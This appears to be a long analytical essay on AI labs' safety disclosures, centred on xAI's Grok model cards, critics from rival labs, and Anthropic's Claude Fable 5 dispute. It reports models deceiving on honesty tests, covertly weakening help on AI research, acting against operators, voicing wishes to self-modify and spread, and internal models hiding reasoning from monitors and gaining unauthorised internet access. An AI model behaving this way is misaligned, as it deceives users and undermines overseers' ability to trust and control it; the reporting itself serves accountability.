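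xAI's explanation of the trigger is plausible and unusually specific. Willison had at first focused on a different instruction, about not shying away from politically incorrect claims if they are well supported, so outsiders would probably not have worked out this explanation alone. But xAI did not address why a few lines of instructions could affect the underlying model so strongly. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the instructions cannot push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If it could do that to Grok, he concluded, xAI's approach to safety must be much looser than its competitors'. Bicking offered no tests of the other models, but his reasoning is sound as far as it goes.

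xAI's statement on Grok 4 itself, which Willison linked on 15 July, covers two faults. When users asked for the model's surname, it searched the internet, found the viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about something, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company. xAI said that it had changed Grok 4's instructions and posted the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code, "for transparency". Zvi noted that the company also added a few basic safeguards after the launch, which he thought inadequate.

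The searches for Musk's views involve both kinds of complaint. Marks had cited them as an example of behaviour that xAI had not documented. The surname fault was a fluke that a reasonable tester could miss, but the searches were hard to overlook. Willison told the Associated Press that anyone could ask a pointed question on a controversial subject and watch the model search X for Musk's posts. So either xAI did not test how Grok 4 handles political questions, or it did and saw nothing wrong. Readers could have learned which from a card. xAI did publish its changed instructions, which is more transparency than some companies offer, but they do not show what it had checked before the launch.

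The writer Sarah Constantin raised two possibilities, that xAI was careless or that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never call itself MechaHitler. If xAI was careless, ordinary pressure from customers and public opinion can deal with the problem, and there is no deep lesson about AI. If the problem is unsolved, companies need better research and should be cautious about relying on AI where mistakes have serious consequences. Zvi thought that both were true, but that this particular failure was not very hard to prevent and that xAI had plainly acted irresponsibly.

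The distinction matters much less for the documents. Companies know how to record which tests they ran and what they found, so xAI could have published that information no matter how hard it is to control a model's behaviour.

Some people thought the criticism itself did harm. By Zvi's unfriendly account, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people should stop talking about the MechaHitler episode and stop warning of AI doom, because AI systems learn from what people write about them. This argument has some merit, since xAI's own explanation for the surname fault is that Grok 4 found the meme online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, answered this kind of objection by saying that a system that gets less safe when people criticise it is badly designed, and that the critics are not to blame. His argument is stronger, because developers cannot control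 what people post and so have to build models that can cope with it. Cowen's worry also doesn't apply to the missing card, because asking for test results gives a model no meme to repeat.

### Hendrycks's reply

Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and is a director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, offered the only substantive defence of xAI on testing. He wrote on X that it was "false" to say that the company had done no dangerous capability evaluations on Grok 4, but he gave no details of the results.

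There is decent reason to believe Hendrycks that xAI ran tests. He has built his career on AI safety, and a false statement about it would seriously damage his reputation. Companies also do a lot of unpublished safety work. Calvin French-Owen, who had left OpenAI three weeks earlier after a year there, wrote in the same week that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there". So it would be a mistake to infer from the missing card that xAI had run no tests.

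Barak had said that there was no information about xAI's evaluations. He had not claimed that xAI did no testing. Hendrycks's reply revealed only that some tests existed, so Barak's criticism remained almost entirely true.

Hendrycks's statement that xAI tested Grok 4 gives outsiders very little information about whether the model is safe, because it would be true in any of three cases. Grok 4 might have scored so low on questions about biological weapons that it needed no extra protection. It might have scored worryingly high, in which case its safety would depend on what xAI did next. Or the tests might have been too easy or too few to show anything either way.

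The version of the model also matters. SecureBio got opposite results on DNA screening from an early and an updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra. If a lab says it tested a model but not which version or which safeguards were on, readers can't tell what the result means.

The reply also does not address Barak's complaint about harmful advice. A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often with its safeguards off. Whether the model refuses an ordinary user's request for help with a chemical weapon is a separate question, and a company can do excellent work on these evaluations while neglecting refusals.

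The Seoul exception for information that would increase risk might justify keeping the test questions and the model's answers private. It would not justify withholding a list of the subjects xAI tested, the dates, the names of any outside testers or the overall conclusion, all of which other labs routinely publish.

xAI had also shown that it was willing to let outsiders check some of its results. When the company brought Grok 4's ARC-AGI scores to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the foundation tested the model itself on data that xAI had never seen and confirmed the scores. xAI therefore had independent support for its claim that the model was unusually clever. For its safety, the public had a short post by an adviser until xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out in August.

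Al-Sibai concluded that it was impossible to say whether xAI had done any testing and that, without a card, it did not matter much. The second claim is too strong, because unpublished tests can still lead a company to add a safeguard or delay a launch. That would benefit users, even though they have no way to find out whether it happened.

### Who else joined in

Marks and Barak are the only current employees of rival labs whom Fortune, Futurism and Zvi name as criticising or defending xAI. Employees of Google DeepMind or Meta may have posted something that attracted little notice. Describing the critics as researchers "at other labs" can make two people from two companies sound like a larger movement.

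Zvi praised Barak but thought him much too generous, because in Zvi's view the steps Barak described and those OpenAI was taking were clearly insufficient. Some people on X attacked Barak from the other side, including by calling him a sign of the rot of Western civilisation.

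## Can criticism from a competitor's employee be trusted?

Boaz Barak began his thread on Grok 4 by saying he had not wanted to post because he works for a competitor of xAI. Working for a competitor is a conflict of interest because it could distort a critic's judgement, even if it doesn't. That is a good reason to check the critic's claims, but it doesn't make them false.

### Reasons for doubt and for trust

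Frontier labs sell to many of the same customers, and bad publicity can lead them to switch. When Anthropic angered developers in June 2026, the analyst Dylan Patel reported that usage was shifting from Anthropic to OpenAI, according to the newsletter digest Smol AI (2026). This is one person's report, but OpenAI can gain when a rival loses trust. Employees usually hold shares in their company, so they can gain too.

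Anthropic has a more specific interest. *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, in The New Voice of Ukraine, recounts that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 because they thought OpenAI put commercial growth above safety, and that Anthropic has presented itself as the responsible company ever since. Marks therefore helped his employer's brand when he called a rival reckless, even if he never thought about that. OpenAI had a separate quarrel with xAI's owner, Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who was suing it at the time.

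Bias can also affect whom a critic picks. xAI was about the easiest target in the industry that week. Barak named Meta among the companies that publish cards, only three months after critics had complained about Llama 4's card. If researchers criticise only the worst company, the public can get too favourable an impression of the others even when every complaint is accurate.

On the other hand, these critics do this kind of work themselves. The field is small and people change employers often, so a false accusation could damage a researcher's reputation among future colleagues. The accused company also has experts who can respond, as Dan Hendrycks did for xAI.

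### Three tests

Three questions help in deciding how much weight to give a critic of this kind:

- Can other people verify the claim?
- Does the critic hold their own employer to the same standard?
- Does speaking cost the critic anything?

The most important question is whether the criticism can be verified, because a critic can be right even if they are hypocritical and risk nothing by speaking. Asking about the critic's hypocrisy and personal risk is most useful when nobody outside can check the claim.

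Outsiders could check most of Marks's and Barak's criticisms. Anyone could see that Grok 4 had no system card, and any subscriber could test Barak's claim that it gave dangerous advice without a jailbreak. The exception is Marks's suggestion that xAI did no safety testing, which Hendrycks contradicted.

Marks and Barak have mixed records on consistency. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had issues but, in the posts that Al-Sibai and others quoted, did not mention Anthropic, though he had little to admit about it at that point. Barak had more to admit about OpenAI, but he mentioned neither deep research nor GPT-4.1. Admitting OpenAI's lapses would have made his thread more persuasive.

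Calvin French-Owen's account of OpenAI, which appeared on the day Barak posted, is also relevant to consistency. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, notes that the staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000 during French-Owen's time there, so a year's service put him in the top 30% by seniority. French-Owen regretted that OpenAI left most of its safety work unpublished. He also wrote that many people there worked on safety, and that they focused more on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as an AI that seeks power.

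French-Owen's account is one person's impression, but he was defending OpenAI against the view that it neglects safety, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate its secrecy. Barak had said that publishing the results of risk tests was one of the habits the industry needs. French-Owen did not say how much of the unpublished work was such tests, so his account does not prove that OpenAI fell short of Barak's standard. It does suggest that OpenAI and xAI differed in degree, since OpenAI also kept much of its safety work private.

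Marks and Barak suffered little for speaking out. Strangers insulted Barak on X, but neither employer appears to have objected, and Barak had a Harvard post to return to. Criticising a rival is probably the safest kind of public criticism for a lab researcher. Their willingness to speak out is therefore no extra reason to believe them, and their case depends on the claims others could check.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

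From August 2025 to November 2026, no employee of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appears to have drawn press attention by criticising OpenAI or Anthropic over a missing, late or thin safety report. Some may have made such criticisms in posts that few people noticed.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then still Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic on X of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulators would crush open-source AI. He was objecting to something a lab had published, whereas Marks and Barak objected to something a lab had not published. Meta had built its AI strategy on open models, so it had its own interest in opposing such regulation. Outsiders could judge whether Anthropic's evidence was weak, but they could not check LeCun's claim about its motive.

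The silence has several possible explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic may have given rivals less to complain about, since they usually publish long cards for their flagship models. Staff at the other three companies also had weak records of their own. Large companies may discourage their staff from posting about competitors, though nobody has shown that this explains the silence.

Researchers at rival labs are the people best able to spot flaws in Anthropic's reports but, whatever the reason, they have rarely challenged those reports in public. Anthropic's good reputation may justify this.

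### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced its own dispute over a system card in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page card, and within hours readers found a paragraph in it disclosing that the model would deliberately give weaker help when it detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

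Fable 5 openly switched users to a less powerful model when it applied its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Its limits on AI development were "not visible to the user", so a researcher could get a poor answer without ever learning that the limits had affected it. Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that building them into the model would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

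Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source start-up, told WIRED that Anthropic seemed to be saying it trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Behnam Neyshabur, who co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist before leaving, mocked the idea of a model that became "a bit dumb" when a project on Alzheimer's disease reached its AI component.

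None of the critics Goldman and The Decoder name worked for a rival frontier lab at the time. Several still had a stake in the outcome, because they build AI models or use them in research. But their claim was easy to verify, since Anthropic had put the policy in writing.

Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the limits altogether.

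The critics knew about the hidden limits only because Anthropic had disclosed them. If it had left the paragraph out, users might not have suspected anything for months, if ever. Companies can therefore learn from this kind of criticism to disclose less. I don't think critics should hold back because of this, since the policy was bad and the criticism changed it, but it is a reason to treat a company that reports an unpopular fact differently from one that reports nothing.

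The episode also tested whether Anthropic's staff would hold the company to its own standards. Goldman quotes one of them on the release, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before. He called the model "super exciting" and its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Goldman does not quote him on the secrecy.

### Grok 4.5 and "silent" downgrades

Five weeks later, xAI seemed to criticize Anthropic in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July. The company wrote in the introduction, "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models," and added that it did not reserve any uses of its model "as uncompetitive".

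xAI named no rival in that passage, but it is easy to guess which one it had in mind. In the benchmark tables further on, it lists Anthropic's model as "Fable 5 (max, with fallback)". It may have been thinking of OpenAI too. In an internal test of 29 AI development tasks, xAI recorded that GPT-5.6 Sol had refused two and GPT-5.5 had refused one.

The word "silently" was already out of date as a criticism of Anthropic, which had promised in June to end the secrecy. The rest of the criticism still applied, since Anthropic openly restricted some uses. xAI's promise about its own model is hard to verify because users can't easily detect a silent downgrade. They mostly have to trust xAI, as they would have had to trust Anthropic if it had not disclosed its limits.

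A company's claim in its own product document is also weaker evidence than a named researcher's complaint, because no individual put their reputation behind it and xAI had an obvious reason to advertise a model with fewer restrictions. A year after Barak complained that Grok refused too little, xAI was presenting rivals' restrictions as a defect. Both criticisms could be fair, since one model can be too willing to help with chemical weapons while another is too reluctant to help with ordinary research.

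### Do safety warnings serve commercial interests?

The Fable 5 dispute strengthened an older suspicion that labs talk about danger to hold back competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly raised the status of the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", though he did not say that the argument was right.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, made the point more sharply. Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. In a thread that Willison quotes, Howard argued that a company that has the best model and wants AI to slow down should make sure its own organisation can't use that model. This is a fair test of sincerity, although a company might fall behind less cautious rivals if it were the only one to follow his advice.

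By November 2026 the charge had extended to legislation. Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial advantage. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Rich labs can pay for expensive testing required by law, but small competitors may not be able to. A law could also restrict open models directly, because their makers can't recall them or monitor their users.

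President Trump went further and called demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, The New Voice of Ukraine reports. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the labs run on, said labs should shut down if their models prove unsafe but called the current fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. He also has an interest, since a slowdown could reduce demand for chips.

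The labs' best reply is that they have accepted real setbacks for the sake of safety. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal system used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic stored users' prompts for up to 30 days to run Fable 5's safety checks, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted the model internally because of this. After Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough in the models' safety.

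Promises are weaker evidence than delays, and the delays were limited. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after its pause ended. Anthropic also listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, but companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the listing is weak evidence of what its executives believe.

The labs can believe their warnings and still profit from them, so evidence that they profit does not show whether the danger is real. The profit motive is also a weaker objection to a demand for a safety report than to a demand for strict laws. Marks and Barak wanted xAI to publish Grok 4's test results, which would have cost a company with its resources very little. In the posts that reporters quoted, they did not ask regulators to restrict the model.

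### Staff who criticise their own employers

Researchers who accuse their own company usually have more to lose than those who criticize a competitor. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some believed researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

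The sources said the most advanced models had become hard, and sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with the risks.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even when that costs it money. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company announced a general halt to releases, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

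These employees pass the consistency test, since they were judging their own companies. They also had a reason to keep quiet, because many probably held shares and Anthropic had only recently gone public. Their criticism is unlikely to be marketing. Calling a model "too powerful to release" could be flattering publicity, but they also said that the models deceive their monitors and that their bosses care too much about money.

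The anonymous employees' warnings are hard to verify. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out that Mills did not name the employees, and outsiders can't examine the models. The number of sources helps, but readers can't tell how senior they were or how many worked on safety. Anyone could check that Grok 4 had no card, so on that narrow point Barak's claim is better supported than anything the anonymous staff said, even though they risked more.

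People who criticize a lab's leadership under their own names have often already left the lab. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company in March 2025 of "rewriting history" about its cautious launch of GPT-2, an early model, according to Fortune (2025). Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but he gave no examples. Anthropic thanked him for his work and told CNN (2026) that he had not been its head of safety.

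Fear of the consequences may explain some of this silence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter, in which safety staff spoke out after losing support and the company responded by reorganising their team. Legal agreements have also kept people quiet. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* worried that non-disparagement agreements stopped well-informed people from criticising the company, so their silence proved little. OpenAI told former staff in 2024 that it would not enforce such agreements.

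Current employees do sometimes speak under their own names when their bosses agree with them. Infobae reports that in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for regulating the pace of AI development. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it too. Signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed takes little courage, and this one did not accuse any company of hiding its test results.

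Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Mills's article by saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. At a hearing, lawmakers could ask them which models they meant and what the tests had found, then ask the companies the same questions.

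## What did xAI publish after the criticism?

xAI published its first system card and its first finished safety framework on 20 August 2025, five weeks after Boaz Barak's thread. Cards for six more Grok models followed over the next year. Some appeared on launch day, but others came late, and they varied a great deal in how much they told readers about safety.

| Model | First public availability | First card | Reporting lag |
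|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | late August 2025 | late August 2025 | a few days at most |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | none |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | none |
| Grok 4.20 | about mid-February 2026, as a beta | 7 April 2026 | about seven weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
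| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | probably none |

The card dates are the ones xAI printed on the documents, so a card could have gone online slightly later than its date suggests.

### The overdue framework

xAI had promised a safety framework in the Seoul commitments, long before Grok 4, and it published a draft just before the French summit. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), a file from 10 February, the company planned to release an updated version "within three months", which meant by about 10 May. xAI (2025) repeated the promise in a copy from 20 February.

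The deadline passed without a new version, as the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out in a blog post. According to the press article *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, the group also complained that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", and that xAI had not explained how it would choose and apply measures to reduce risk. Companies had promised in the Seoul text to explain this. The limit on scope mattered in July, because xAI could have argued that the draft did not cover Grok 4, which was already in development in February.

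The draft did contain something that xAI later dropped. For several tests of dangerous knowledge, the company listed a limit of "X%" with an example figure in brackets, and said it would choose the real numbers later. Grok 4's scores, which xAI published in August, were above every one of the example figures for biology and hacking that can be compared:

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 |
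|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | 15% | 60% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in biology protocols) | 20% | 47% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | 79% |

These scores show that the draft's figures would have been hard to meet, but not that xAI broke a rule. The figures were only examples, and xAI tested Grok 4 with its safeguards off, whereas the draft can be read as limiting what a model does with them on.

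xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the finished version, came out 102 days after the May deadline and has only two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 questions from a set of restricted biology and chemistry queries, which xAI built with SecureBio. And it must be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in a test called MASK. xAI wrote that it planned to add more thresholds.

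The framework doesn't commit xAI to publishing a system card at launch. The company says it "may publish" several kinds of information, including benchmark results shared "with relevant audiences" when it releases a major model. So a late card did not break xAI's own policy, but it fell short of what other labs did for their flagship models.

xAI also claimed that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief, other than a state, from stealing critical information about its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, found this implausible. He noted that Musk said the following week that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. If an insider could do that, a criminal who recruited an insider might be able to do it too.

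### The Grok 4 card

The Grok 4 card is only about seven pages before the references, but it contains much more than Google's April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gives scores for refusals, deception, biology, chemistry and hacking, and describes how xAI ran the tests.

The most important finding is that the developer version of Grok 4 scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test and the consumer version scored 71%, while human experts average 22.1%. xAI called Grok 4's biology abilities "expert-level" and the area of highest concern. It responded with filters that block detailed help on critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons.

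Marks and Barak had wanted to know what xAI checked before it released the model, but the card doesn't include this. xAI reported results for the August versions, those "now available to our customers", with the safeguards it had added by then. It gave no results for the model as it was on 9 July and no date for any test. The card makes Dan Hendrycks's claim that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities more believable, but it doesn't show whether the tests came before the launch. xAI also didn't say when it added the filters, so the public may have had unfiltered access for weeks to a model with expert-level virology skills.

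Grok 4 answered between 0% and 1% of thousands of harmful requests in six languages, even when xAI tried to trick it. But it complied 14% of the time on AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks with software tools.

Outsiders got worse results. Stein-Perlman reports that in the week after the card appeared, Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions to make a nerve agent, though it soon stopped. He suggested that xAI's test questions might have been unrealistic, for example by stating a harmful purpose openly. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a product page for its cloud customers, also warns that the model did worse on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than other models Microsoft sells directly. This warning carries some weight because Microsoft had a reason to sell the model.

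xAI also changed the card quietly. According to Stein-Perlman, the first version attributed some of the outside hacking tests to the UK AI Security Institute. xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August but kept the claim that outside testing showed Grok 4 to be weaker at hacking than a human professional. It announced no change and left the "last updated" date at 20 August. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the institute not wanting to be named, but xAI gave none.

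### The MASK rule

MASK measures whether a model says things it doesn't believe when it is under pressure to lie. It has 1,000 questions, and each one works in three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful.
2. The tester asks for the same fact in a neutral setting, to find out what the model believes.
3. The tester compares the two answers and counts a lie if the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

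Stein-Perlman gives an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it says yes to the tourist but no when someone asks it plainly. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies this way. Grok 4 scored 43%, which is under xAI's limit of 50%.

xAI uses the rule as its test for "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Stein-Perlman's main objection is that MASK has little to do with that risk. A model that tells a tourist what its instructions imply is being too obedient. The models that worry safety researchers have hidden goals of their own, and such a model would have every reason to answer honestly in a test so that its developer would trust it.

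He also thought 50% was far too high, and higher than it sounds, because the other half includes refusals, evasions and questions on which the model has no settled belief, as well as honest answers. By his figures, an older model, Grok 2, lied 63% of the time, gave no clear answer 23% of the time, and was honest only 14% of the time. Finally, training models to pass a particular test makes the test less informative. He would have preferred xAI to plan how to monitor and restrain models that might be untrustworthy, or to audit them.

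The argument for xAI's rule is that it set a number, even if a poor one, so anyone could check whether the company complied. Many safety policies are too vague for an outsider to ever show a breach. xAI broke its rule within about a week.

At the Grok 4 launch, Musk's team promised a coding model for August, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). That model was Grok Code Fast 1, and xAI reported in its model card that the model lied in 71.9% of cases on the MASK honesty benchmark. xAI released it anyway, judging the risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at potentially dangerous tasks and because xAI expected people to use it for programming rather than as a general assistant.

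Both reasons make sense on their own. A weak model that lies a lot is less dangerous than a strong one. But the sentence that sets the threshold makes no exception for weak models or coding models, and xAI did not acknowledge that it had exceeded its own threshold. Its February draft had allowed for releases whose benefits outweigh the risk on a particular benchmark, and xAI could have openly invoked such an exception. Coding is also an odd choice of safe use, since a programming agent runs commands on real computers, and a programmer needs to know whether its account of what it did is accurate.

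The breach shows that the rule did not bind xAI. It also shows some honesty, because xAI published the number that convicted it.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced the August policy on 30 December and declares compliance with California's new disclosure law. It keeps the rule word for word and adds no exception for coding models. It also repeats the company's plan to add more thresholds, but adds none.

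### Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1

For a few months xAI published its model cards on time. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for a cheaper version of Grok 4, found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below Grok 4's. It concluded, in almost the same words xAI had used for Grok 4, that the model presented "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control".

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) presents the model as an update with more natural conversation. xAI wrote that its testing before release was "largely similar" to what it had done for Grok 4.

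Nearly five months later, xAI ran a new kind of audit on several models, including Grok 4.1, for its next card. Its November tests had not included this audit. In conversations designed to draw the model into misuse, Grok 4.1 cooperated 33% of the time, compared with 19% for Grok 4. It also went along with users' delusions 8% of the time, compared with 4% for Grok 4. By these measures, Grok 4.1 was less safe than its predecessor.

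### Former staff and the Grok 4.20 card

In February 2026, as a wave of engineers and two co-founders were leaving xAI, two former employees spoke anonymously to The Verge. One called safety "a dead org" at the company. The other said Musk was trying to make Grok more "unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Musk replied on X that safety is everyone's job at his companies and that a separate department would exist only to reassure outsiders.

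Musk has a point that a safety team without authority achieves little. But someone has to run the evaluations and decide whether a model passes, and if everyone shares that responsibility, the work can easily go undone. The two accounts are anonymous, and at least one speaker had left before that month, so they may not describe the company as it was then. They do fit Stein-Perlman's judgment from the previous summer that xAI had only a few safety staff.

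Two months later xAI published its best card, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The card is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety work had ended, but it came out about seven weeks after the public beta opened, the longest delay for any of the seven models. Calling the release a beta would not justify the delay any better than Google's "experimental" label did for Gemini, since xAI acknowledged in the card that Grok 4.20 was already available in its consumer apps.

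The card has a section on loss of control. xAI penalised the model in training for harmful tendencies such as deception, then tested it for lying, flattery, overconfidence and sabotage. It built its automated audit on Petri, a tool from Anthropic's researchers in which one AI system constructs detailed scenarios to see whether another will misbehave. xAI also wrote that it had trained the model to reason about its refusal rules in a way "similar in spirit" to an OpenAI paper on deliberative alignment. Boaz Barak, who co-wrote that paper, had asked nine months earlier whether xAI did any safety training.

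Some of the results are uncomfortable, which is a good sign in a document of this kind:

- Grok 4.20 sometimes acted against the people operating it when it saw evidence of terrible harm, such as a plan to flood a village, though less often than earlier models did.
- It had become more willing to help with misuse when its instructions encouraged it, with a rate of 32% against 16% for Grok 4. xAI explained this as a side effect of following instructions better.
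- When asked what it would do with no duties, it expressed wishes to modify itself, increase its intelligence and spread.
- It said aloud that it might be in a test in 9% of the audits, and xAI conceded that it could also have suspected this without saying so.

xAI was less open about two other results. On AgentHarm, Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of malicious tasks, about twice Grok 4's rate of 14%. On AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, attackers succeeded 33% of the time, against 2% for Grok 4. xAI didn't print Grok 4's figures next to the new ones, so only a reader who opened the old card would notice. The setups may have differed, since xAI had given Grok 4 an explicit warning about such attacks. Even so, a jump from 2% to 33% deserved an explanation, and xAI instead wrote that its training had greatly improved the model's resistance to attack.

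Grok 4.20 scored 27% on MASK, well within the limit, and xAI called it significantly more honest than Grok 4. But xAI used a modified version of the test, and the 43% it gave for Grok 4 matches the figure in the August card. If xAI did not rerun Grok 4 on the modified version, some of the improvement could come from the change to the test.

### Grok 4.5

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July 2026. It was the company's first release since it went public and bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, dates the public launch to 9 July and complains that it came with no safety documentation. That was true at the time, but the card followed on 14 July, six days after the 8 July launch.

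In the introduction, xAI wrote that the card's primary purpose was "to detail the capabilities" of the model, so that readers could see where it is most useful. About half of its 22 pages are charts that compare Grok with rivals on coding, office work and similar tasks. In the half on safety, xAI reported, for example, that the model complied with 1.1% of harmful requests, and with 0.73% under jailbreak attacks. It refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions. If these questions match the restricted set in xAI's framework, the model met the 1-in-20 rule.

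The section on loss of control was gone. xAI reported no alignment audit, no sabotage tests, and no results for AgentHarm or AgentDojo, the two tests on which Grok 4.20 had got worse. These omissions matter more for Grok 4.5 than for an ordinary chatbot because xAI was selling it mainly as an autonomous agent. A brief section on "behaviors" covered bias, flattery and MASK.

The MASK score fell to 0.67%, but xAI had changed the grading so that answers in which the model is obviously playing a role no longer count as lies. The change is reasonable, since a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant may be treating the exchange as a game, but the new score can't be compared with April's 27% or Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9%. In the same section, xAI called the result a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", although its December framework had made the score a condition of release. Since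 the previous August, xAI had treated the score as a statistic, with no consequence for failing.

xAI now used the document differently in two other ways. It described the model's biology knowledge as "sub-threshold" without saying what the threshold was, although Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, about three times the average expert's score. xAI also tested how well the model could do AI research, which OpenAI tracks as a dangerous capability, but presented a high score only as an advantage.

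xAI replaced the card on 20 July, and in the revised version it added the revision date but no list of changes. One change corrected an unfair comparison. On CyberGym, a hacking test, the first version gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0%, because the model had refused every task, next to 80.4% for Grok. Since the chart was supposed to measure ability without safeguards, the zero was meaningless. In the revision xAI took Opus's score of 78.1% from Anthropic's system card, and added two rival models that beat Grok. The comparison was possible only because its competitors had published their own results.

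The revision also introduced an error. The first version listed scores of 85.3% for Grok 4.5 and 84.8% for Opus 4.8 on a test of answering questions by web search. The second listed 38.4% and 40.7%, the same as their scores on an unrelated database test a page earlier. xAI had evidently copied the wrong numbers, since its next card gave the original ones again.

### Grok 4.6 and the disputed card

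SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) says the model shipped without a model card, for the second release in a row. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is also dated 12 August.

The card's date is probably right, or nearly so. SpaceXAI's list of changes for 17 August includes corrections to earlier results, so a version must have been public before then, at most five days after the model's release. The company also gave the Grok 4.5 card its real, later date rather than the launch date, which makes it less likely that it backdated this one. Forkast published no later than 13 August, and the simplest explanation is that it wrote its article before the card appeared or did not find it. If the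 card came out some hours after the model, the card's date and Forkast's account would both be correct.

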